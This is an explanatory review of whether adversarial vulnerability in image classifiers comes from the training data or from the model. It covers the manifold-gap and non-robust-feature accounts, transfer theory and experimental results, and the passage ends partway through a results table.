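# Whether the training dataset or the model architecture is the root cause of adversarial vulnerability

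## Adversarial examples and what it means to name their root cause

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported such inputs for every image classifier it studied. It also reported that separately trained networks of different design often misread the same altered images. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) reviewed six explanations for why adversarial examples exist and found none that the whole field accepts. Much of the disagreement is about where the fault lies. Different networks may misread the same images because they learned from the same dataset, or because engineers build and train them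 in much the same way.

An image classifier is a function f that takes a list of pixel values and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. The surface where regions meet is the decision boundary, and an image's margin is its distance from that boundary. An attack is a search for a small change to an image that moves it across the boundary into a region with the wrong label.

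Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the best-known case. They started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every pixel value they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and they moved the value by 0.007 in the harmful direction. The picture looked the same, and GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption under the reprint in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*. A step of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, the finest difference that such a file can record. In symbols, the altered image is

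x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost that training tries to reduce, θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label, ∇ₓ J is the slope of the cost with respect to each pixel value, and ε is the size of the step.

### Limits, attacks and scores

The meaning of "slightly" depends on how the perturbation is measured. For a perturbation δ with components δ₁ to δₙ, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by much. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7.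 Two points drawn at random from the same space typically lie more than 22 apart, according to the formula for mean squared distance in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

The limit is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can submit inputs and see outputs. An attacker can target a black-box system through transfer, which means making an adversarial example on a surrogate model and trying it on the target.

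Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the stated limit. An input should strictly count only if no perturbation within the limit changes the model's answer, but nobody can search every point in a region of 3,072 dimensions, so evaluators run a set of strong attacks and count the failures. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, their figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may find failures that the others missed. For the same reason, a defence needs adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and targets it. NIST notes that defences in this field have a history of passing weak tests and then failing against stronger attacks.

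Standard training chooses θ to make the average of J(θ, x, y) small over the unmodified training inputs. Adversarial training puts the worst case in its place. It makes small the average of

max J(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ within the limit,

so each update fits the model to perturbed inputs that carry the original, correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used a cheap version, averaging the cost on each clean image with the cost after one step of the kind that fooled GoogLeNet. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on such one-step examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result is now history, and one-step attacks are too weak to establish robustness by themselves.

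Definitions of an adversarial example also differ on what counts as a wrong answer. By the prediction-change definition, x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x). By the true-error definition, it is one if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), where c(x′) is the true label of x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the second the error-region definition and identify two conditions under which the definitions agree: the classifier is right about the original image, and the perturbation is too small to change the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate classifier and a tiny perturbation. Experimenters rely on this because they seldom have labels for perturbed images, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes. A common substitute, used in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and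 Time-Limited Humans* (2018), is the label people gave the clean image.

In theoretical work, defining adversarial examples by prediction change can give very different results from defining them by true error. A perfect classifier, correct on every possible input, still changes its prediction at the true border between two classes. An image right beside that border therefore has an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition but none under the true-error definition. So a theorem that every classifier is vulnerable can hold under one definition and fail under the other. Usage is even looser outside the mathematics. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a definition that requires only that an attacker intend to cause a mistake, not that the perturbation be small. The argument about root causes, however, mostly concerns small perturbations.

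### What belongs to the data and what belongs to the model

People who blame "the data" may mean any of four things. Two of these are the dataset, which is the finite collection of labelled images used to train a model, and the data distribution, which is the probability distribution from which those images are assumed to be drawn. Szegedy and colleagues separated the two by splitting the MNIST training set into disjoint halves of 30,000 images each. Networks trained on different halves have different datasets but the same data distribution. A weakness that appears in both networks cannot come from the particular images in either half, though it may still come from the distribution.

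Faulty labels can make a model vulnerable even when the images are sound. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) list both wrong labels and coarse labels as sources of trouble. Splitting the class "animal" into "cat" and "dog", for example, may improve robustness without changing the images. Finally, the fault may lie in representation, meaning the resolution, range and precision with which a scene is turned into numbers. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, keeping the subject of each picture the same, and found that attacks became easier as the number of pixels rose. If that is a fault of the data, it does not come from the choice of pictures. However, they leave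 open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from the architecture of the networks, so the finding does not establish that the data are the root cause.

"The model" also needs to be broken into parts. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections, and it determines which functions a network can represent. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the objective. Many different functions fit the same dataset equally well, and the optimiser strongly influences which one training produces.

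Two networks with different architectures often share an objective and an optimiser as well as a dataset. If they fail on the same inputs, this shows at most that the difference in architecture did not matter. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) infers from transfer that adversarial examples exploit the data distribution "or the learning process itself". This ambiguity dates from the earliest work on the subject. Szegedy and colleagues took shared failures as evidence of blind spots connected to the data distribution "in a non-obvious way". A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, took shared failures as evidence of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms".

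Some proposed mechanisms involve both the dataset and the architecture. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) studies networks that represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions. The concepts then have to overlap, so changing one disturbs the others. In synthetic settings, this overlap was enough to create adversarial examples. The number of concepts worth representing depends on the data, and the number of available dimensions depends on the architecture.

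### A picture of the data manifold

Almost every point in the space of possible images is meaningless static. Natural photographs are thought to lie on or near a data manifold, a region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, much as a sheet of paper is nearly two-dimensional in a three-dimensional room. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 images of a single class vary in about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. Their method tends to underestimate when samples are few, so the true number may be higher, but it would still be far below 3,072.

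A two-dimensional example shows why this might matter. The images of class A are at the point (1, 0) and those of class B are at (−1, 0). All the data lie on the horizontal axis, which represents the manifold. The vertical directions are off the manifold, and the dataset has no examples there. Density, the number of samples or amount of probability per unit volume, is high around the two points, low between them, and zero above and below the axis.

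A classifier that answers A whenever x₁ + k·x₂ is positive classifies the whole dataset correctly for every value of k, because x₂ is zero throughout. Its margin, the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary, is 1/√(1 + k²). With k = 0, the boundary is perpendicular to the x₁ axis and the margin is 1, the largest possible. With k = 10, the boundary is nearly parallel to the axis and the margin is about 0.1. The shortest step across the boundary then moves about 0.01 along the axis and 0.1 off it. Test accuracy is perfect in both cases. Machado and colleagues attribute the general form of this idea, a boundary tilted against the manifold, to Tanay and Griffin.

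*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares real adversarial perturbations with the principal components of the training data, which are straight axes ranked by how much the images vary along them. The top components contribute very little to the perturbations, which fits the drawing, where perturbations point off the manifold. However, components in the middle of the ranking each contribute more than those at the bottom, where the data hardly vary. Straight axes are also only a rough approximation of a curved manifold, so these results support the off-manifold picture but are some way from proving it.

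### Three readings of "root cause"

The strongest form of the claim that the dataset is the root cause is that every model trained on a dataset such as CIFAR-10 will have adversarial examples, whatever its architecture, objective and optimiser. A single robust model trained on the same data would refute this. But robustness comes in degrees, so the claim remains vague until its defender specifies what robust accuracy, under what perturbation limit, would count as an exception.

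A more modest claim is that the vulnerability arises only if the data has some particular property, though the model or its training may have to contribute something too. Stated loosely, this is close to trivial, since every trained classifier is a product of both data and learner. It becomes interesting once someone names the property and predicts what happens without it. The claim may also be true of some adversarial examples and false of others. One candidate property is the presence of non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on natural data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that work by adding or removing these features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. If bugs are common, non-robust features cannot be a necessary ingredient of all adversarial examples.

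Calling the dataset the root cause can also mean that it explains most of the differences between models, so that the robust accuracy of classifiers in use varies more with their training data than with their architecture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) partly supports this claim. It finds that the training paradigm (supervised or self-supervised, for instance) matters little compared with the quality of data curation and the scale of the model. The support is only partial because model scale is not a property of the data.

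Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another. If a hundred networks all train on the same images and fail equally badly, the dataset may well be what makes them fail, but it explains none of the differences between them, because they all share it. Conversely, the dataset could account for nearly all the variation in robust accuracy among models trained in the standard way, even though a different training objective would have protected every one of them.

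### Two tests

Evidence on these claims comes mainly from two kinds of experiment. One holds the data fixed and varies the model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy, has a simple example on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. After standard training, the network WideResNet-28-10 correctly classifies 94.78% of clean test images and 0.0% under attack. The same architecture, trained on the same dataset with a form of adversarial training called feature scattering, scores 89.98% on clean images and 36.64% under attack. The difference must come from the training method. The leaderboard's top entry reaches 73.71% under attack, but it combines a much larger network with adversarial training and 300 million synthetic images, so its lead can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

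Adversarial training is hard to treat as a change to the model alone, because the model trains on inputs that the dataset does not contain. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the procedure to asking for labels on new points, except that a rule replaces the human labeller and copies the label of the nearby original. Whoever wrote the threat model supplied the extra information that the label holds everywhere within the perturbation limit. It is reasonable to count the dataset as fixed, since no new photographs are added, but a defender of the data explanation can fairly reply that the method fills gaps in the dataset.

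The other experiment varies the data and keeps the architecture, objective and optimiser fixed. The experimenter changes the number of images, their selection, their labels or their resolution, and trains again from scratch. If standard training then yields a robust classifier, the original data lacked something or contained something harmful. It is hard to change one property of the data without changing others. Xiong and colleagues give the example of reducing the number of dimensions, which also leaves fewer features for telling the classes apart.

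Both tests can come out positive for the same failure. In the two-point drawing, suppose that training starts with k = 10. If we add a few labelled examples well above and below the axis, the tilted boundary gets some of them wrong, and training the same learner on them straightens it. Keeping the original examples and adding a penalty on large k to the training objective also straightens the boundary, so the success of a remedy on one side does not rule out a cause on the other.

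## The view that classifiers inherit the gaps in a shared dataset

Gaps in a dataset can cause a classifier to make mistakes even when every image is sound and every label is correct. No finite dataset covers every possible input, so a classifier must draw part of its decision boundary through regions with no training examples. If different classifiers draw the boundary there in much the same way, an input that fools one of them will fool the rest.

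Machado and colleagues trace a related idea to Szegedy's group, who pictured image space as densely filled with adversarial "pockets" of very low probability. In *AutoGAN*, Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018) treated the pockets as gaps in the sampling of the data manifold and described how a gap would shift the classifier's decision boundary.

### The manifold-gap argument

Images of two classes, A and B, lie on separate manifolds, which the training images cover unevenly. Suppose there are no training images from the part of A's manifold that faces B. The nearest training images of the two classes are then further apart than the classes themselves, and all the extra distance is on A's side. A classifier that places its boundary equally far from the nearest examples of each class will therefore place it inside the region that belongs to A, and will label any image of A beyond the boundary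 as B. If classifiers of every architecture keep these distances roughly equal, their boundaries all shift towards the gap and they all misclassify the same images.

Lindqvist and colleagues argue that this accounts for the main facts about adversarial examples. The examples transfer between classifiers because the boundaries have shifted together. The changes can be imperceptible because the space on both sides of the shifted boundary belongs to the same class, so a tiny step across it produces an error. Adversarial training helps because the extra training points fill the gaps, and retraining moves the boundary.

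This explanation is a hypothesis, which Lindqvist and colleagues introduce with the words "in our view" and illustrate with a drawing. Their experiments test a defence on MNIST images of threes and sevens, and none measures the gaps, the margins or whether two classifiers' boundaries coincide. They support the low-probability pockets by citing Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), but *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes adversarial examples as forming large, contiguous regions rather than small scattered pockets.

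Two of the three researchers, Lindqvist and Izmailov, later put the conclusion more strongly in *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They point out that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks and very different classifiers, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. Because these classifiers "have only one thing in common, the dataset", the two conclude that the dataset and the shape of its manifold must be the cause.

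This argument by elimination is weak, because the classifiers have other things in common. They all receive images as the same list of pixel values, and they are all designed to make few errors on average. On the manifold-gap account, they must also share a tendency to place their boundaries equally far from the two classes, because otherwise a gap would not lead different classifiers to put their boundaries in the same place. So even if the account is right, the dataset is one of two causes, and this shared tendency is the other.

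*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also attributes adversarial vulnerability to the dataset, and on better evidence. The researchers set out to produce a robust model by changing only the training set, to show that vulnerability is "mainly a property of the dataset". However, they trace the vulnerability to non-robust features, which a dataset could have even if it had no gaps.

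### A worked example in one dimension

Let each input be a single number x. The true class is A when x is below 0.5 and B when it is above. The training set has examples of A from −2 to −1 and examples of B from 1 to 2, but none between −1 and 1. A learner that places its boundary equally far from the nearest examples of the two classes puts it at 0, so it mislabels every input between 0 and 0.5.

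Very different classifiers learn this boundary. A support vector machine, which maximises the margin between classes, puts it at 0. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, and a decision tree that splits midway between neighbouring examples put it there too. All three correctly label the input −0.01 as A. If an attacker adds 0.02, all three switch to B, although the true class is still A.

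In general, let a be the nearest example of A, b the nearest example of B, and t the true boundary. The learned boundary is (a + b)/2, and it misses the true one by

t − (a + b)/2 = ½ [(t − a) − (b − t)].

The error is half the difference between the gaps on A's and B's sides, here (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. A wide empty interval causes no error if the true boundary is in the middle of it. If the examples of B started at 2 instead of 1, the interval would grow from 2 to 3, but the learned boundary would move to 0.5, which is correct.

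New samples in the gap correct the error if they come from both sides. An example of A at 0.4 and one of B at 0.6 put the boundary at 0.5. The example of A alone would push it to 0.7, and the learners would misclassify class B inputs between 0.5 and 0.7. Since the true boundary lies between a and b, the learned one is never off by more than half the distance between them, so dense sampling near the boundary guarantees a small error.

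### Why the perturbations in images are so small

The example does not explain why tiny changes fool classifiers on ordinary images. In one dimension, a tiny change changes the label only if the input is already close to 0, where the dataset has no examples. An input that resembles the training data, such as one at −1, has to move a full unit, half the distance between the two classes, before its label changes.

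Small changes to almost any image can fool a classifier that has had only standard training. The WideResNet trained this way on RobustBench classified no test images correctly under attack. Attackers can usually fool such a network on its own training images too, and those images are not in a gap in the dataset. Gaps between the classes may explain why the boundary between them is misplaced, but they do not explain why it runs so close to images in the dataset.

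Part of the answer is that images have many dimensions. Only one point on a line is equally far from −1 and 1, but in the earlier two-point drawing every tilted boundary is equally far from both examples, however small its margin. Equal distances from the two classes therefore do not guarantee that learners agree or that their boundaries stay away from the data.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that when a manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, many directions lead off it, and an attacker can look for adversarial examples in all of them. Later work cited in *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) found that classifiers trained on clean images have decision boundaries that follow the data closely, with shallow dimples around the images.

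The regions that networks assign to a class also extend far beyond the class itself. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, and found that it has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the corresponding human concept. In 2026, they still describe the origins of adversarial examples as "mysterious". But in the one-dimensional example, the learned region for B is too large by only a thin strip.

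Proponents of the gap account can still argue that the gaps lie around the manifold instead of along it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) separates these two possibilities with synthetic images, for which the experimenters knew exactly what was on the manifold. The 66 million training samples left little room for gaps along the manifold, and most ordinary errors were on hard-to-classify images close to the true boundary. Adversarial examples were still common, and they lay off the manifold. Adding small perturbations to the training data, or restricting the attacker's search to the manifold, made the attack over 90% less effective.

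This weakens the original argument that more natural images would eventually fill the gaps. Natural images do not occur off the manifold, so adding more of them cannot fill that space. The dataset therefore leaves the model's behaviour there undetermined, and it is doubtful that the dataset can be the whole cause of errors there.

### Sparse regions and blind spots

Gaps along the manifold may affect which images are easiest to attack, even if they do not create most adversarial examples. Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that classes with densely packed samples tend to have higher robust accuracy, and that adversarial examples are commonly found in low-density regions. They consider this intuitive because a region with few samples gives a learner little information about what belongs there.

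The most detailed study of the question is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They tested whether adversarial training protects networks less well on test images that are unlike the training images. Raw pixel distance is a poor measure of likeness, so they fed each image into a network, took the values from one of its later layers, and averaged their distance to those of the five nearest training images. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often as this distance grew, whether the network that supplied the values had gone through standard or adversarial training.

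Zhang and colleagues also compared the three datasets with one another. Attacks succeeded on 6.4% of correctly classified test images in Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% in MNIST and 37.9% in CIFAR-10. The estimated divergence between training set and test set, which is zero when two distributions are identical, rose in the same order, from 0.046 to 0.119 to 0.571. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trend within each dataset, because it includes only three cases and their attack limits differ (0.1, 0.3 and 8/255). Another of their measures, the average distance from a test image to the training set, is also slightly larger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

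Zhang and colleagues then looked for "blind spots", valid images that the training set covers poorly. They took ordinary test images, with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, and replaced each value x with αx + β. An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and β lightens the whole picture. The digits remained easy to read, and the network classified them as accurately as before, but it became much easier to attack. Lower contrast also shrinks the differences between digits, so the researchers counted successful attacks both under the usual limit of 0.3 and under a limit reduced in proportion to α.

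| MNIST test images | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| α = 0.9, β = 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| α = 0.9, β = 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| α = 0.8, β = 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| α = 0.7, β = 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| α = 0.7, β = 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The proportional limit removes most of the effect of the mildest change but very little of the effect of the strongest. On Fashion-MNIST, setting α to 0.9 and β to 0.05 raised attack success from 6.4% to 62.6% without the proportional limit and to 55.95% with it.

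These results show clearly that adversarial training protects images like those it used and may not protect others. They show less clearly whether the density of the training data matters. Zhang and colleagues applied their own distance measure to rescaled images and found almost the same distances as for the originals, too close for a defender to tell the two apart. Either the measure misses the relevant kind of distance, or the rescaled images are vulnerable for some reason other than being far from the training data. For example, the network might have learned a defence that works only at the original contrast.

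Low data density may also help adversarial examples transfer between models, but it does not appear to be necessary. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that pushes images away from the data distribution. The resulting examples fooled unseen models more often than those of earlier methods, by up to 40% in some cases. In *OMG-ATTACK*, Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) kept their adversarial examples close to the data manifold and also obtained strong transfer, which they attribute to the attack depending more on the data than on any one model.

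### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gap argument relies on different learners drawing their boundaries in similar places. Tramèr and colleagues tested this directly, first by counting the directions in which an attack works. Let g be the slope of the network's cost with respect to the input. A small perturbation r raises the cost by roughly g · r. If an error requires a rise of γ, and perturbations have ℓ2 length ε, then r must point sufficiently along g, with the cosine of the angle between them at least

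α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

The squared cosines between g and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² such directions can meet the requirement. If α is 0.2, the limit is 25. This calculation assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the length of the perturbation.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, of which 24.87 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The often-repeated figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the 24.87 average, but it depends heavily on the architecture. For two convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, the averages were only 15.18 and 2.24. The perturbations were also fairly large, with an ℓ2 length of 5. For one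 of the simpler models in the same study, a step of about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class reached the decision boundary.

A second set of measurements compared the boundaries of a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network. In most cases, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the data, in adversarial directions and in the direction of a real example from another class. In one pair of neural networks, an adversarial step crossed the first boundary after an average distance of 1.64 and the second after only 0.32 more. This is good evidence for one step of the gap argument, at least on MNIST and on a malware dataset that gave similar results, but it does not show that the boundaries are there because of gaps in the data.

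Agreement between models is weaker on larger images. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, made adversarial examples for three ImageNet architectures and tested each set on the other two. With a standard attack at a perturbation limit equivalent to 8/255, between 14% and 42% transferred. With an attack that stops soon after crossing the surrogate's decision boundary, the rate fell as low as 6%. That lower rate could occur even if the models' boundaries were close but not identical, because the attack barely overshoots. The standard attack's rates are harder to reconcile with the claim that all classifiers err in the same places.

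Theory also gives a reason to expect accurate models to agree, but it applies mainly where data are plentiful. *TRS* (2021) proves that two classifiers with low error must have close boundaries in regions of high probability. The result extends to perturbed inputs only if the attack keeps their distribution close enough to that of clean inputs. The manifold-gap argument depends on the boundaries agreeing in the gaps, where low error on the data does not guarantee agreement.

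### Deriving transfer from the shape of the data

Tramèr and colleagues also asked when the data distribution alone would make adversarial examples transfer. They considered an attack that uses no model and instead moves every input in the direction from its own class's average image to the other class's. If the averages are close together, as they are in many image datasets, a short move is enough for the attack to work.

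Their theorem covers classifiers of the form f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into a list of features and w gives each feature a weight. For a neural network, φ stands for all the layers before the last. The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the weights must point at least partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, by an amount well above the classifier's error rate. Second, φ must be "pseudo-linear" for this attack, meaning it turns a shift between the class averages in pixel space into mostly a shift between the class averages in feature space. Under these conditions, the attack has a probability above zero of fooling the classifier.

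The attack did more damage in experiments than this modest guarantee requires. On MNIST threes and sevens, it cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a quadratic model from 99.3% to 51%, and of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network did not satisfy the second assumption, and its accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. The theorem explains transfer by the data and the model together, because the class averages come from the data and φ is part of the model.

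The same paper gives a counter-example to the idea that a shared dataset is enough to make adversarial examples transfer. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in threes and equal signs in sevens. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative without the other, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and use the sign of the product to identify the digit. Before the alteration, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the models. Afterwards, both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. The dataset was artificial, but the result shows that two models trained on the same examples, with the same gaps, can be vulnerable to different perturbations.

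Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), derive transfer from the geometry of the manifold instead. They assume that natural data lie on a smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space, that different classes are at least 2λ apart, and that perturbations are shorter than λ. They also assume that the target is perfectly accurate on natural data. Their strongest assumption is about the models. Both surrogate and target must have the form

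f(x) = s(x) · φ(x), with φ(x) = (r − d(x)) / (r + d(x)).

Here φ is a single number, rather than a list of features as before. The factor s is positive for inputs nearer to what the model has learned as one class and negative for inputs nearer to the other. The term d(x) is the distance from x to the model's learned approximation of the manifold. The value of φ is 1 on that approximation, 0 at distance r, and negative further out. The sign of f decides the class, so an input that moves more than r away from the learned manifold changes class even if s stays the same.

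Adversarial examples should then transfer from a surrogate to a target that has learned the same manifold and the same r. The classes are too far apart for a perturbation shorter than λ to change the sign of s for an image that the surrogate has learned to place in a class. Such a perturbation can therefore fool the surrogate only by changing the sign of φ, and φ is the same in the target. The surrogate need not be accurate, which fits earlier experiments in which examples made on poor surrogates still fooled good targets.

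The manifold's curvature determines whether such adversarial examples exist. Chen and Liu define a thickness Δ as the distance the manifold can expand at right angles to itself before parts of the expanded region meet. If r is smaller than Δ, every natural image has an adversarial example off the manifold. A sharply bent or folded manifold has a small Δ, and some of its images may be safe. For example, in a tightly wound spiral with coils one unit apart, no point between two coils is more than about half a unit from the curve, so an attacker who starts on an inner coil and can take only short steps never gets 0.6 units from the curve. Chen and Liu suggest that this is one reason transfer attacks often fail.

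The model depends partly on an assumption about the classifier, not only on the data. The paper justifies its choice of φ by the widespread belief that networks learn the geometry of their training data as well as the classes, but nothing in the data requires a classifier to reverse its answer at distance r from the manifold. When an ordinary neural network approximates the exact formula, the paper proves only that the surrogate's adversarial examples lower the target's confidence, not that they change its answer. The paper also constructs a surrogate and a target for the same manifold with a different φ, one that does not change sign directly above the learned classes. For a broad set of images, the surrogate's adversarial examples then do not transfer to the target.

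## The view that datasets contain predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al.) argues that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Standard training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses any pattern that helps it predict labels, including patterns too faint for people to see. If a faint texture is common in pictures of cats, the network will use it to predict "cat", just as it uses ears and tails. An attacker can then replace that texture with one from another class without visibly changing the cat. Collecting more natural images would not make a classifier robust if those images contain the same kinds of patterns. Networks trained on the same data tend to pick up the same faint patterns, which would explain why an image that fools one network often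 fools others.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution. Its usefulness is the average

E[y · f(x)],

which is positive if f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature is ρ-useful if this average is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. Its robust usefulness is the average after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each input:

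E[min y · f(x + δ)], with the minimum taken over all δ within the limit.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, or simply robust, if its robust usefulness is at least γ for some γ above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. It points to the right class on natural inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one on average.

### Many weak features

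*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution that has such features. Suppose each input contains 900 numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.1y and variance 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. Any one number has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. Averaging the numbers cancels out most of the noise. The average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or about 0.033, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is therefore right 99.87% of the time.

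Suppose an attacker shifts every number by 0.2 against the label. Each shift is only a fifth of the number's standard deviation, but all 900 move the average in the same direction. The average's mean becomes −0.1y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. With d numbers of mean ηy, accuracy is Φ(η√d) before a shift of 2η and Φ(−η√d) after it, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As d grows, a smaller η gives the same accuracy, so a classifier in a higher dimension can rely on features that are more weakly correlated with the label, and a smaller shift will make it fail.

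Tsipras and colleagues also gave each input one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Its usefulness is 0.90, and because a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign, its robust usefulness is still 0.70. The average of the weak features, once rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of −0.95, so it is slightly better than the strong feature on natural inputs but much worse under attack.

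The most accurate classifier for this distribution adds the log-odds from the strong feature to those from the weak features. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and the weak features together contribute about 18 on a typical input. After the shift, the weak features count just as heavily toward the wrong class, and accuracy falls from 99.95% to about 0.6%. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for a support vector machine, which also relies mainly on the weak features.

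More data would not solve this problem, unlike the errors described in the manifold-gap argument, which dense sampling would remove. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with an error rate of e on natural inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. A classifier that is 99% accurate on natural inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

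The example depends on the weak features being independent of one another within each class. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so averaging them cancels less noise. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for the idea on MNIST, where a linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to those below a certain strength. Testing the idea on deep networks required a different kind of experiment.

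### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features predicted the labels. They first trained a network in the standard way. For each training image, they then chose a new class, perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that class, and replaced the correct label with the new one. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. These changes are small enough that a person would see an ordinary dog labelled "cat", for example.

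They chose the new classes in two ways. In one version, they picked each class at random, so an image's visible content was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, they gave every image the class that followed its original one in the list. The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learns from it will label dogs as cats and fail on a normal test set.

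A new network trained in the standard way on these images still classified many unmodified test images correctly. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026 with similar results. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified, correctly labeled test set.

| Dataset | Trained on original images and labels | Random new labels | Fixed-rule new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
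| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2026 repeat | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |

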